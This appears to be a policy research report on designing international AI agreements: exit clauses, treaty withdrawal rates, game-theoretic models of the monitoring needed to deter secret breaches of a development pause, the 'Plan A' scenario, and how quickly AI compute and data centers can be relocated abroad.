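In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government that signs a treaty doesn't know how it will turn out, and a right to leave limits its loss if it goes badly. He therefore expects an exit clause to attract more states and to make them willing to accept broader or deeper obligations.

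Suppose a government thinks an AI agreement has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to it and a 20% chance of costing it 60, perhaps because a rival outside the agreement catches up. If it cannot leave, the agreement is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4

and it will not sign. If it can leave at a cost of 5 when things go wrong, the agreement is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7

and it will. The other parties could even ask for deeper terms that cost it another 6, and it would still sign.

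Omitting a withdrawal clause may not keep states in an agreement. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no such clause. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, in the 1950s, when its constitution had none either. All four returned within a few years and agreed to be treated as if they had only paused their participation. An exit clause also lets a government that no longer wants to comply leave instead of cheating.

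Helfer also describes the drawbacks of easy exit once a treaty is in force. Members may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, obtained the changes it wanted, and withdrew the notice before it took effect.

Members that expect others to leave also invest less in the agreement. As in the earlier weakest-link example, a government may refuse a sacrifice such as closing a data center if it doubts that its partners will stay, because the sacrifice is worthwhile only if they do.

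According to Helfer, easy exit is safest when members can deny the agreement's benefits to a state that leaves. If the benefit is a public good, the leaver keeps it, so negotiators have more reason to restrict exit. The five states around the Caspian Sea restricted exit in a 2003 treaty on marine pollution. The drafters removed a withdrawal clause from an early version, and all five states had to ratify the treaty before it took effect.

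An AI agreement could offer benefits from both chip sharing and a cap on training runs. By Helfer's reasoning, easy exit would suit chip sharing better than the cap.

### Why possible exit lowers the best promise

Richardson and Stähler (2019), in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, ask how much two states should promise each other when either can later leave. In the first of the model's two periods, the states agree on the weight λ that each must give the other's welfare when choosing its policy, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own). Before the second period, events change how much each government values the policy, and each decides whether to stay. If either leaves, both go back to acting alone.

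In a simple version of their example, a state that exercises restraint *a* while the other exercises restraint *b* gets

θ(a + b) − a²/2

where θ is the state's stake, or how much it values restraint by either of them. If both stakes are 1 and there is no agreement, each state chooses a restraint of 1 and gets 1.5. Under full cooperation, with λ at 1, each chooses 2 and gets 2.

Suppose the first state's stake falls to 0.6, perhaps because a new government worries less about AI accidents. Full cooperation then requires a restraint of 1.6 from each state. The first state would get 0.64 by staying and 0.78 by leaving, so it leaves. If the two states had set λ at 0.5, the first would get about 0.84 by staying, and the agreement would survive.

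With these payoffs, a state leaves if

its own stake < the other's stake × √(λ/2)

The table shows how this threshold rises as the agreement gets deeper.

| Weight on the other's welfare (λ) | A state leaves if its stake is below this share of the other's | Share of the possible joint gain, if both stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 61% | 94% |
| 1 | 71% | 100% |

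The last step toward full cooperation adds only 6% to the joint gain but makes the agreement easier to break. Richardson and Stähler prove that if full cooperation would carry a risk of exit, the best agreement always involves less than full cooperation.

They also prove that the best agreement never completely removes the risk of withdrawal. Slightly deepening the deepest agreement that neither state would ever leave produces a gain in nearly every case, and causes an exit only under the most extreme combination of stakes. The two states should therefore accept a small risk, and a later withdrawal does not prove that they designed the agreement badly.

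This second result assumes that stakes can take a continuous range of values. Suppose instead that the first state's stake has a 30% chance of falling to 0.6 and otherwise stays at 1, while the second state's never changes. Even if its stake fell, the first state would stay at any λ up to 0.72. A λ just above that would raise the chance of exit from zero to 30%, so the two states do best to stop at 0.72. If a single foreseeable event, such as an election, accounts for most of the risk of exit, negotiators may therefore do better to choose terms that would survive it.

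In Richardson and Stähler's simulation of two identical states, greater uncertainty about the future made it best to promise less, but only up to a point. As the possible stakes were spread more widely around the same average, the best λ first fell and then rose.

The formula above helps explain why. If each stake can move by up to 20% in either direction, and all values are equally likely, full cooperation has about a 2% chance of ending in exit. Lowering λ to 0.89 removes that risk and gives up only about 1% of the joint gain. If each stake can fall almost to zero or almost double, full cooperation fails about 71% of the time. Lowering λ to 0.5 then gives up a quarter of the gain, and the agreement still fails half the time. When stakes vary this widely, caution reduces the risk of failure by less for each unit of gain given up, so the states may do better to promise more and accept that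 the agreement may not last.

This result comes from one simulation and is not a general rule. In the other, where one state was nearly twice as sensitive to the other's policies, the best λ fell steadily as uncertainty grew. In both simulations, greater uncertainty also reduced the share of possible gains the states could expect to achieve.

A difference between the two parties' stakes breaks the agreement. If their stakes rise and fall together, even full cooperation can be safe. An AI accident that alarmed Washington and Beijing equally would give neither a reason to leave, but a breakthrough that made only one of them confident might give one of them a reason.

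The model also rules out renegotiation after the stakes change, on the grounds that a lasting institution needs fixed rules. When the first state's stake falls to 0.6 in the example, full cooperation leaves it 0.14 worse off than withdrawing, but is worth 0.82 to the second state. The second state could easily pay it to stay, so a clause allowing parties to revise the terms might prevent some withdrawals.

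If the states can set a different λ for each period, the best agreement starts with full cooperation and requires less later, when the stakes are uncertain. Belfield's plan for AI does the reverse, starting with a duty to notify and adding stricter duties over time. His order may still be better for rivals who distrust each other, because the model assumes that both states know each other's stakes and that an institution can enforce the agreed policies, and neither is true of the United States and China.

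### Joining and promising are separate decisions

The two arguments mostly concern different decisions. Helfer's insurance argument is about whether a state signs at all. Richardson and Stähler assume that both states sign, because the one that benefits more can pay the other at the start, and they ask how deep the agreement should be. In their model, negotiators also cannot remove the option to exit, since a sovereign state can always abandon an agreement. A stricter exit clause would therefore lead to deeper promises only if it made leaving less attractive.

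They still seem to disagree about depth, since Helfer expects a right to leave to make deeper terms possible. They disagree because they make different assumptions about bad outcomes. In the model, the agreement always produces a joint gain, so every exit destroys value, and upfront payments compensate a state that may lose later. Governments negotiating over AI cannot count on such payments, and an agreement might turn out to harm all its members. A right to leave is most valuable under those conditions.

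Evidence on what attracts states to a treaty is limited. Peacock and colleagues studied which states signed 619 environmental agreements, mainly between 2004 and 2014. They found that states were more likely to sign agreements with longer notice periods for withdrawal, although few agreements had them. This suggests that some governments care more about being protected from other members' sudden exit than about being able to leave quickly themselves.

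States were also more likely to sign an agreement if its withdrawal clause resembled those in treaties they had signed before. Peacock and colleagues suggest that officials prefer wording they know, even when better wording exists. Familiar wording might therefore help an AI treaty attract signatures, but we can infer little from the environmental agreements about how governments would respond to a clause that required them to surrender their chips.

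### How often states leave

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt used the UN's treaty register to count 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. In 572 cases, or about one for every 130 ratifications, a state left a treaty while others remained bound by it.

In an earlier count, Helfer found 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications from 1945 to 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. His total includes routine cases where states dropped an obsolete treaty or replaced it with a newer version. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member.

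Neither ratio gives the chance that a member will leave in a particular year, but data on international organizations come closer. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) analyzes 188 exits between 1945 and 2014, using data compiled by the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Its main analysis has about 162,000 observations, one for each member of each organization in each year, so the average chance of leaving was about 0.12% a year.

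If each of ten parties had a 0.12% chance of leaving each year, independent of the others, the probability that all ten would remain after ten years would be 89%. At the 2% yearly risk used in an earlier example, it was 13%. However, 0.12% is an average over organizations that differ greatly in what they require of their members.

### Which organizations lose members

States are more likely to leave organizations that can overrule them. In Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's analysis, a state was more than twice as likely to leave an organization that could bind its members by majority vote, other things being equal. It was almost four times as likely to leave one with the most delegated powers, including an independent secretariat and the authority to monitor members, settle disputes and enforce decisions. The chance of a state leaving was still small, and the link with delegated powers appeared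 only after the Cold War.

An international agency that inspected data centers and adjusted the compute limit by majority vote would have many of these powers. The finding fits Richardson and Stähler's prediction that deeper cooperation is more likely to end in exit. It also complicates Buchanan and Tullock's point that a right to leave makes majority voting easier to accept, because states that lose a vote may leave.

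Authority had a stronger effect on democracies, especially when their preferences differed from those of other members or when most members were autocracies. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild argue that this is because voters can punish a democratic government for decisions it could not block. If they are right, the United States would be more likely than China to leave an AI agency that could overrule them both.

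One state's exit may also lead others to leave. In the same analysis, a state's odds of leaving were about 21 times as high if the organization's largest economy had left the year before, though the data are compatible with anything from 7 to 63 times. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also concluded from their data that one departure makes others more likely. But a leading state and its allies may leave for the same reason, in which case the first exit didn't cause the rest.

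Larger organizations did not lose many more members than smaller ones. The estimates imply that doubling the number of members cuts each member's odds of leaving by almost half, so the total number of exits hardly changes. The earlier calculation for ten parties gave each added party the same risk, so it may overstate the risk for large groups. But large organizations may keep their members because they require less of them.

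### What leaving costs

Schmidt tested whether states suffer consequences for leaving a treaty by comparing two groups of states before and after an exit. The first group was the treaty's members, and the second was similar nonmembers that had cooperated with the leaver to about the same extent. For each group, Schmidt counted how many treaties it joined that the leaver already belonged to.

Over the seven years after an exit, treaty members joined 7.9% fewer of these treaties relative to the comparison group. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Members did not begin to pull back before the exit, which makes it less likely that relations were already deteriorating for some other reason. States outside the treaty did not change their behavior, so a state that leaves seems to damage its relations with the partners it left rather than its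 reputation with all states.

Schmidt also found that after exits from economic and security treaties, the damage spread to other subjects. The evidence on security is limited, because only 9 of the 222 exits in the main analysis were from security treaties. And losing 29 ratifications over seven years would hardly deter a government that expected to gain a decisive lead in AI.

### Why rare exit is weak evidence

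States tend to join agreements they expect to keep. They rarely withdraw, which could mean that leaving would harm them or that most treaties require too little of them to be worth leaving.

Suppose governments consider 100 possible agreements. Each member of the 90 shallow ones would have a 0.1% chance of leaving each year, and each member of the 10 deep ones a 5% chance. If governments sign all the shallow agreements but only one of the deep ones, the average exit rate across the signed agreements is about 0.15% a year. Someone who used that average to judge a new deep agreement would underestimate its risk of exit by a factor of more than 30.

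Selection affects the other findings too. States that strongly object to majority voting may never join organizations that use it, so the true effect of authority on exit could be larger than the estimate. Schmidt could measure what states lost by leaving only for those that left, and the states with the most to lose probably stayed. A strict exit clause may also seem to keep states in when it has instead discouraged less committed states from signing. Helfer thinks negotiators can use this effect on purpose.

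The records also leave out the exits that would most worry parties to an AI agreement. Schmidt notes that the register does not list a state as having left if it stops complying without giving notice. Threats to withdraw that produce concessions are also missing, including the American notice under the Warsaw Convention.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Recent withdrawals from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines show how a deep commitment can fail when circumstances change. The treaty requires members to give up an entire type of weapon and destroy their stocks. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five cited the growing military threat from Russia, which borders them and never joined the treaty.

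In Richardson and Stähler's terms, the war in Ukraine sharply reduced these states' stake in the ban, while other members' stakes changed much less. The five withdrawals came close together, but this is weak evidence that one led to another, because all five governments faced the same threat. Norway, which also borders Russia, did not withdraw.

The mine ban treaty does not let a state at war leave until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. The restriction prevented a lawful exit but did not keep Ukraine bound in practice. A similar clause in an AI treaty might fail in the same way during a military crisis.

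On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention. Some, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee, require very little of their members. A government has little reason to leave such a body but also loses little by leaving, so a government that wants to reduce its commitments in general may leave even shallow agreements.

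The American exit from the World Health Organization took effect later that month, a year after the United States gave notice. About two weeks after Trump's original order in January 2025, Argentina had announced that it would leave too. Schmidt's data end in 2010 and Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's in 2014, so neither includes these cases. Some of the 66 bodies would not count as international organizations in Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's dataset, but Trump's order to leave them covers about a third as many exits as that dataset records for all states over 70 years. A yearly risk of 0.12% is therefore probably too low for an agreement signed today, even a shallow one.

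## How monitoring and response time deter secret breach

A state that withdraws openly gives the others a notice period in which to react, but after a secret breach they have only the time that remains once they discover it. The *response window* is the time a party has to detect and answer another's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. Even good evidence of a breach comes too late if inspectors find it after the window has closed.

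In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long this window is and what it costs to use it. Gan asks how much monitoring two rivals need to deter a secret breach during a pause in AI development, and whether they would agree to pay for that much.

### The two-country pause

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Under the agreement, both stop making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breach in progress. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each pays 27 × m. Each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.

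| What the country does | What its rival does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | C = 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses and does not respond in time | T = 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | R = 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances, and gets no response in time | S = 0.6 |

Gan builds these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out unopposed. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets

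0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0.

With monitoring, evidence of a breach arrives at random. If it arrives within the response window, the other country can restart its own development, which leaves both with the racing payoff of 1.0. It would restart because waiting would give it only 0.6. Its threat to restart is therefore easier to believe than the threat in the earlier ten-state example, where the nine remaining members would have lost by giving up their restraint.

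### How much monitoring is enough

If the window lasts w months, the chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is e^(−mw). A country that breaches can therefore expect

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

It complies if this is no more than C, which means that

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

Here ξ measures the temptation to breach by comparing a country's gain over racing if its breach succeeds, 2.2, with its gain over racing if it cooperates, 1.5. The natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is 0.383, so with a window of 12 months, the parties need at least 0.383/12, or 0.0319, findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breach.

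They would discover it within the 12-month window only about 32% of the time. That is enough to deter a breach because a country that inspectors catch loses much more than a successful one gains. Compared with complying, it loses 1.5 if they catch it and gains 0.7 if they don't. Its expected payoff is

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

which is no better than it would get by keeping the agreement.

However, this level of monitoring only removes the incentive to breach. If a government breached anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than its rival assumed, it would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the parties would need 0.192 findings a month, six times as many.

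They would not pay for that. Each country accepts monitoring only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as racing after the cost, so

m ≤ (C − R)/η

where η is the cost of a unit of monitoring. With a gain of 1.5 and a unit cost of 27, the limit is 0.0556 findings a month. Even at that limit, inspectors would catch only about half of all breaches within a year. In this example, the two countries can afford to make a breach unprofitable but not to make it likely to fail.

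An agreement is possible when the monitoring needed for deterrence is below this limit, but it is not guaranteed. If each country expects the other to race, each country's best choice is still to race.

### Why the window shrinks

A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of its progress comes from methods that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and has to rely more on its own slower research.

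Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that this doubles research capacity every year. The gap between the two countries' systems stays the same, but a breach that starts later proceeds faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
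|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement fails once the window is shorter than 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. Enough monitoring could still deter a breach after that, but it would cost each country more than cooperation is worth. A standard of inspection that was adequate at the start can become useless later. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breach, the leader can still respond in time when the breach begins on the first day, but when it begins a year later, the follower will have overtaken the leader before inspectors discover it.

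The assumed growth in compute is fast. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. But the total stock of chips need not grow that fast, especially if a pause makes new chips less profitable.

The next table shows how the date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the agreement holds |
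|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then, too little of the pause remains for a new breach to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule.

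Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research also helps deter a breach, because it makes cooperation worth more. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If it matches the leader, the simulated risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk used in the payoffs, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. A breach is worth no more than before, because the follower goes back to its own safety program when it breaks the agreement. With these payoffs, the agreement can hold with a window of 5.44 months.

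The parties could also limit the number of new chips. This would address the cause of the problem, since in Gan's model the window would not shrink at all if compute stopped growing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes something similar for rivals who deter each other by threatening sabotage. Its proposal combines monitoring with limits on AI infrastructure, so that a state needs longer to break out.

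### Closer rivals and a third member

A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for at the baseline cost. An agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, close rivals have the most to gain from an agreement, but on Gan's numbers they also find it hardest to protect one against cheating.

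If the two countries are exactly level, any secret advance puts one of them ahead immediately. Monitoring can then deter a breach only if a country needs a substantial lead before it can use its advantage. At the baseline cost, that lead would have to be at least 6.89 months.

Gan's model has only two countries, but the same bound gives a rough idea of what a third would add. The following is an illustration outside the model. Suppose the third state could make a decisive advance in six months. Deterring it would take

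0.383/6 ≈ 0.0638 findings a month

which is more than the 0.0556 the parties will pay for. If they stopped at 0.0556, inspectors would catch the third state in time only 28% of the time, and a breach would be worth about 2.58 to it, slightly more than the 2.5 it would get by complying. Monitoring would have to become about 13% cheaper before the three could start.

If all members must accept the same level of monitoring, the member with the shortest window determines how much monitoring everyone must accept. The original two members could inspect the third more closely than they inspect each other, but the third might refuse to join on those terms.

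This illustration probably understates the difficulty, because it keeps the two-country payoffs. If three equally strong states each expected a third of the control instead of half, and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, cooperation would be worth 1.9 to each state and racing 0.6, while an unanswered breach would still be worth 3.2. The window they needed would lengthen from 6.89 to about 14.4 months, so even a 12-month window would be too short. A state that discovered a breach would also get 0.6 whether it restarted or waited, so its threat to restart would no longer be convincing.

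### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. If control were worth 8 to each country instead of 4, the necessary window would rise to 8.9 months and the agreement would fail at about month 11. The unit cost of monitoring and the 12 months the follower has to respond to a breach by the leader are also assumptions. If that response window also shrinks as compute grows, the date of failure could move from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

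Deterrence also depends on how dangerous the race is. The payoffs are based on a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's simulation of the same race gives 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster. It could not credibly threaten to restart, so monitoring would deter nothing. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where the simulated race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. More danger always made an agreement more attractive in the hardware-guarantees model discussed earlier, but here it can also weaken the threat that protects the agreement.

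In the model, a breach succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. But in the simulation, a follower that breached on the first day would still lose the race to the final milestone, AI better than human scientists in every field, even if the leader waited the full 36 months. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone in month 39.6. A breach is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

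Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, and a government might restart development because of one. A country accused of cheating could dispute the evidence while the time to respond ran out. The model doesn't include renegotiation or repeated renewals of the agreement. Renewals could make cooperation easier, because a country that cheated would lose future benefits as well as present ones.

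The claim that growing compute shortens the window is therefore more reliable than any particular date. It holds whenever a secret program can use the additional chips, and the window shrinks in every version Gan tests that starts with one.

### When inspection is itself a danger

More monitoring can also make an agreement harder to accept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The paper considers this tradeoff the main obstacle to arms control. *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a seminar summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains that the information inspectors collect can also reveal other military capabilities or targets.

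Verification at AI data centers could leak sensitive information because the same chips can serve companies, intelligence agencies and armed forces. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their proposed agreement carries this risk, but think it is worth taking.

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources. At the start of the pause, each country gains 1.5 and spends 0.86 on monitoring, which leaves 0.64. A country that thought foreign inspections would damage its security by more than 0.64 would refuse to join. By month 18 only 0.04 is left, so even a minor leak could end the agreement. Equipment that confirms compliance without revealing what the chips are doing might solve this problem, but cheaper inspectors would not.

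### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, the most detailed scenario for such an agreement. It describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

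Plan A relies on knowing where the chips are. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers that each side's auditors could inspect. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

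This is much longer than Gan's 12 months, although the secret programs are of similar size. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. The estimates differ mainly in what counts as decisive. Gan's follower starts six months behind and succeeds when it passes a leader that has stopped. Plan A's secret project must go on to trigger an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If a brief lead is enough for a state to cripple its rival, Gan's window applies, and Plan A's five-year pause is far too long for the baseline level of monitoring. If only the final result matters, Plan A has much more time.

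The two also differ on the cost of monitoring. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. In Gan's account, monitoring takes more than half the gain from cooperation even at the start. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, the price of equipment would hardly limit an agreement, though the loss of security from inspections still could.

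The equipment still has to be built and installed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Such verification would help less with chips that a government had hidden elsewhere. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its estimates for secret projects as substantially uncertain, reports that team members had different intuitions about them, and lists this among the areas that need more work.

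Plan A would also make research more open, which again brings transparency into conflict with security. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives rough personal estimates for three arrangements. If companies published all their training code and algorithms, the wider world would have about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, but 38% of progress would leak to secret projects. If isolated auditors released only redacted reports, the figures would be 40% and 24%. If the auditors could send only an occasional yes-or-no signal, leakage would fall to 7%, but the public would learn almost nothing. In Gan's model, such leaks help a follower catch up, and halving the rate at which methods spread lengthens the initial window from 12 to 14.9 months.

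Plan A allows compute to keep growing, because additional chips let developers use safer but less efficient methods. Its co-author accepts that these chips would make a renewed race faster and more dangerous. To reduce that danger, Plan A would place the new American data centers in Mongolia, close to China, and the new Chinese ones in Canada, close to the United States. Neither country could easily defend its data centers there, so each would destroy its own if the agreement collapsed. Both would then be left with smaller reserves of chips that roughly preserved the earlier balance of power. This might make the race after a collapse less dangerous, but it depends on each government destroying some of its most valuable property during a crisis.

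The co-author puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or is on track to do so, at about 20%. Another member of the team estimates a 50% chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within its first ten years. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 6.7% a year, more than 50 times the average rate at which states left international organizations between 1945 and 2014. The two rates are not directly comparable, since an agreement can degrade without anyone leaving. The co-author considers an open breakdown a greater risk than a secret project, and better detection of secret projects would do little to prevent an open breakdown.

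## How quickly compute can be moved and what the move costs

A company can escape an agreement's limits even if every member state stays in it, by moving the work to a country the agreement doesn't bind. This may be less obvious than an open breakdown of the agreement. The company could ship chips it already owns, build new data centers abroad, rent foreign ones over the internet, copy a finished model's weights, or relocate its staff or headquarters.

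| Move | Time | Main cost | Bottleneck | Visibility to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship existing chips | About 5 months into an empty building, less into one already fitted out | Revenue lost while the chips are off | A building with power, and export permission | Legal shipments leave records, smuggled ones may not |
| Build abroad | 1 to 3.6 years to reach 1 gigawatt | Chips, and earnings lost to delay | Electricity | High, including from satellites |
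| Rent abroad | Days to weeks if capacity is free | Rent | Spare capacity with good chips | The owner knows the tenant, others may not |
| Copy weights | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing | Access to the weights, then chips to run them | Very low |
| Move staff or headquarters | Weeks for a team, months or more for a company | Disruption, and staff who refuse to go | People willing to move | Low for a team, high for a headquarters |

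The times for copying, renting chips and relocating people are rough estimates, but the differences are large compared with the 12-month response window at the start of Gan's model. Other parties would usually see a gigawatt data center long before it was finished, but a company that rents chips could be training a model within weeks.

### Where compute is now

According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025, and less than 5% was in the European Union. They also report that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in mid-2026.

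No other country could quickly take over work on the American scale. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of data center capacity to come online in the United States in 2027, more than double the 2026 figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Some of the largest plans elsewhere are in the Gulf states. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes an American agreement with the United Arab Emirates for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The whole campus would equal about an eighth of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027, and it would depend on chips whose export the US government could block.

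Limited space abroad slows leakage but doesn't prevent it permanently, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that requirement halves about every eight months, as Egan reports, then two years from now a developer could match the capability produced by today's largest training run with an eighth of the compute.

### How long building takes

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large AI data centers, found that these sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of power. The shortest time is a projection by Elon Musk's company xAI for its Colossus 2 site, and it matches the 12 months that Finke gives for the fastest planned gigawatt site. Finke's four months is for the fastest facility already completed, and most builders could not match it. In its build-time data, Epoch allows 150 days just to fit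 out a building and connect its equipment once the roof is on.

These times start when satellite images or permits show work on the site, so they leave out most of the planning. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also exclude early planning, counting from when a project has its main permits and a source of power. They estimate 22 months to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes about another year.

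Data center build times vary widely. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts running in 13 months, while the company Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to start operating a 100-megawatt site. Companies can also change their plans after construction starts, as OpenAI did when it pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

Many of the delays come from getting electricity. Large transformers, which the grid needs to change voltage, take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from natural gas, partly because gas plants are fairly quick to build.

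In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt American data center is worth about $10 billion over its life, and opening a year late reduces that by about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70–80% of the initial investment and cost about the same everywhere, so a company loses little by building in another country if it can get power there as quickly.

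In the same model, an Emirati data center is worth about 3.5% more than an American one, though a prolonged war with Iran would make it worth 7.8% less. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second place among the ten countries studied to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. If licensing and inspections delayed American projects that long, some companies would have a financial reason to put their next data center abroad. These figures are for a site that Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider too small for frontier training. A larger project would have fewer countries to choose from.

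### What happened when Texas paused approvals

Texas provided a partial test in 2026. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the grid. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the pause put 20% of planned American capacity at risk of delay (Walton 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*).

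The August order did not cover projects with their own power or sites outside ERCOT's grid, such as those in El Paso (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). Abbott closed these gaps on September 21 by also halting environmental permits (Infobae, *Texas bloquea todos los permisos para centros de datos*, 2026). Officials still had trouble enforcing the order, and in October they suspended 17 more permits and shut down an automated portal that was still issuing them.

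The state resumed environmental permitting on November 16. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports on its audit are due by December 10.

Reporting up to early December identifies no project that left Texas because of the freeze. Developers hurried to get permits before a new governor took office in January, and some planned their own power plants, according to *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* (Tom's Hardware). The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*).

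Neighboring Oklahoma shows little sign of an influx of data centers. Oklahoma City and Edmond extended their own pauses in November, and an Edmond council member said no data center developer had approached the city, according to KGOU's *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center development* (2026). KGOU's *Report finds Oklahoma’s data center ‘readiness’ in nation’s top third* (2026) reports that an industry advisory firm still ranked Texas first among the states for data center readiness.

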